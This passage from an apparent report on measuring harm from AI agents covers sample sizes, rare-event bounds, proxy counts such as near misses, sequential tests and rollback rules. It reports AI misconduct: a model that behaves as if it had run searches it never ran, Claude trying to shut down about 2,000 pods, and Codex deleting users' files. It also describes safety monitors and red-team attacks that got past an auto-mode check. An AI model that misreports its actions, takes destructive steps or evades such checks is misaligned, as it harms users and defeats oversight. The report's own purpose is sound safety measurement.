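Low take-up greatly increases the number of sessions needed. If only 40 per cent of the offered group uses a feature that raises harm by half, harm across the whole group rises by 20 per cent, and each group needs 4.3 million sessions instead of 785,000. Testing a banner that raises use of the feature from 20 to 30 per cent would take about 71 million sessions per group.

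The formula also treats every session as independent, but sessions from the same account resemble each other. To correct for this, Naqvi and colleagues multiply the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of sessions per account and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If 1 per cent of accounts cause all the harm, $\rho$ is about 0.01, and with 50 sessions per account the trial needs about 50 per cent more sessions. Regions have a similar problem on a larger scale, because a company may have only a few dozen of them.

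In the email example, the company would see a 44 per cent rise in successful fraud in its own records. To detect that rise, it would need about 99 frauds in the holdout. There were 50 frauds a month before the change, so if half of the accounts are in the holdout, the trial would take about four months.

The company may not see any of the worst accidents. If the chance of harm in each session is $p$, the chance of no harm in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$. Zero harms in $n$ sessions are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about $3/n$. Drug researchers use the same rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who took a painkiller, and notes that even if none had liver trouble, the true rate could be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected a few cases anyway,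 so they added a comparison group of patients who had not taken the drug.

In the email forecast, errors costing $1 million each occurred about 0.45 times per million sessions. A trial of 100,000 sessions would have a 96 per cent chance of containing none. A large company can measure rarer events because it has more sessions to check. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions by its staff's agents over five months, and no real session triggered the highest severity level. If there were 20 million sessions, the rate is probably below 1 in 7 million, but that covers only incidents the monitor can recognise.

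### A forecast that OpenAI checked

Williams and colleagues tested a forecast the way a company would have to. They took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to count misbehaviour in the replies. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real traffic, then counted misbehaviour the same way in conversations from 7 to 21 days after release.

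Across three releases, when the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. A test made of prompts that had caused trouble before did so in seven. The simulation was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main reason seems to be that the simulation didn't reproduce ChatGPT's real working conditions closely enough.

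The method could test the email forecast's weakest assumption, that the agent still makes an error in one session in 2,000. It can't estimate how many more sessions people will run or who will join, because it reuses earlier users' messages. It also misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

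### What to count when harm is rare

A company can get an answer sooner by counting something more common than harm, such as accidents that a safeguard stopped just in time. Anthropic describes a near miss of this kind in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which some computer clusters run programs) and auto mode blocked it. Such counts help only if they rise and fall with actual harm, and each can fail to do so:

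| Measure | Why it might rise without more harm | Why it might fall although harm rises |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Staff get better at reporting them | Nobody is watching the agent |
| Actions that users reverse | The undo button is easier to find | Users notice mistakes too late to undo them |
| Planted commands that get through | Testers write harder ones | Developers tune the check to the test |
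| Blocked requests | The filter gets stricter | Offenders learn to avoid it |

Better detection can look like more harm. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions a month and a filter blocks half of them. The next version attempts 800, and a better filter blocks 80 per cent. Blocked actions rise from 500 to 640, while those that get through fall from 500 to 160. Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, saw at least one block in about 10 per cent of sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

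Planted commands avoid part of this problem because the testers know which ones are dangerous. OpenAI tests its automatic reviewer on invented cases because its staff's ordinary work contains too few dangerous ones. But the result depends on which commands the testers plant. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past auto mode, and the share that succeeded fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the check. Anthropic warns that 7 per cent isn't the failure rate in real use. The catch rates in the planted-command study with paid testers may also differ from those in real use.

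A company could look for changes in misuse by tracking what illicit services charge. If the price of sending 1,000 fraudulent emails falls after a release, sending them has probably become easier. However, prices also fall when buyers lose interest, and a seller with few rivals may keep the savings instead of lowering the price. If demand grows along with supply, the price may hardly move while fraud increases. Sales figures would help tell these cases apart, but outsiders usually see only the advertised price.

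The best protection against misleading counts is to use the same detector in both groups and leave it unchanged during the trial. If it finds 30 per cent of the harms in each group, the total will be far too low, but the ratio between the groups will be right. The company can check whether the detector finds the same share in both groups by having reviewers grade a random sample of sessions without knowing which version each came from.

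### What the company's own records leave out

Even a perfect trial on the company's own accounts would measure only the 44 per cent rise in fraud on those accounts, not the 27 per cent rise across all tools. To find the difference, AI companies could compare the payment details of banned accounts, or researchers could track activity elsewhere, as they have done for deepfake sites using a synthetic control.

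The victims of a fraudulent email are not usually the company's customers and may never learn that an agent wrote it. The company could put a hidden code in each outgoing message so that email providers could report complaints to it. It could then compare complaints about emails from the new and old versions. Decoy mailboxes, like the decoy servers that record booter attacks, would catch some fraud that nobody complains about. Banks and police have better figures for money lost, but they can rarely connect a loss to a particular tool.

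Public collections of incidents are useful mainly for finding kinds of accident that the company hadn't thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex deleted some users' files. Willison quotes the head of the Codex team as saying that there were "a handful of reports" and that the deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox or automatic review. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes one case, in which an investor lost most of the files in his home folder. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry drawn from press reports, makes the problem sound much larger by saying it affected users globally. None of these accounts gives the number of sessions with full access, so we can't tell from them how common such deletions are.

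Offenders may also take a year or more to work a new tool into their methods, so measurements from the first three weeks would mostly miss any harm they cause with it. The company could keep a small holdout group for a year, but some of those customers would leave.

### When to pause or go back

The company should decide before the release what results would make it stop the rollout, because afterwards the staff who built the feature and the customers who like it will have reasons to explain bad results away. Microsoft temporarily withdrew its block on macros because customers complained, but strangers who receive fraudulent emails have nobody at the company to complain to.

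*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, recommends releasing to a growing share of users, with automatic triggers for rolling back. An ordinary significance test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent only if it is run once, so a company that runs one every day will eventually get a false alarm. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix avoids this problem with tests that allow continuous checking, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives a version for counts of bad events.

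A simple test of this kind needs two equally large groups of accounts, one with the feature and one without. If the feature has no effect, each new harm is equally likely to come from either group. If it raises harm by half, each new harm has a 60 per cent chance of coming from the group with the feature. The company starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 (0.6/0.5) for each harm in the group with the feature and by 0.8 (0.4/0.5) for each harm in the other group. It stops the trial if the number reaches 20. When the feature has no effect, the chance of this ever happening is at most one in 20, however often the company checks. After 30 harms with the feature and 10 without, the number is about 25, so the trial stops. A single fault that damages many accounts should count once, because the test assumes that harms are independent.

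For the email agent, the rules might be:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The agent may have caused a loss of more than $100,000 | Stops new connections that day and investigates |
| The running number for serious errors reaches 20 | Returns the test group to the old version |
| A stage ends and the extra harm could still exceed the agreed limit | Extends the stage instead of adding users |
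| The detector changes or stops recording | Adds no users until both groups have comparable records |

A single large loss pauses the rollout but doesn't reverse it, because the old version could have caused one too. The agreed limit should be set by weighing the harm against lawful users' time, as in the forecast. Anterola and colleagues propose a similar limit on expected harm for whole models. On their illustrative figures, the only option that clearly meets this limit is keeping the most advanced models inside the company.

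The rules should also cover restarting after a pause. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents with it. Before resuming, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved to see whether new safeguards caught the misbehavior.

Reversing the rollout may not undo all of the harm. An offender who has learned a profitable fraud with one-click connection may now be willing to spend an hour on set-up, and users used to leaving the agent unsupervised may keep doing so. The limits should therefore be strictest in the earliest stages, when few people have had time to form such habits.
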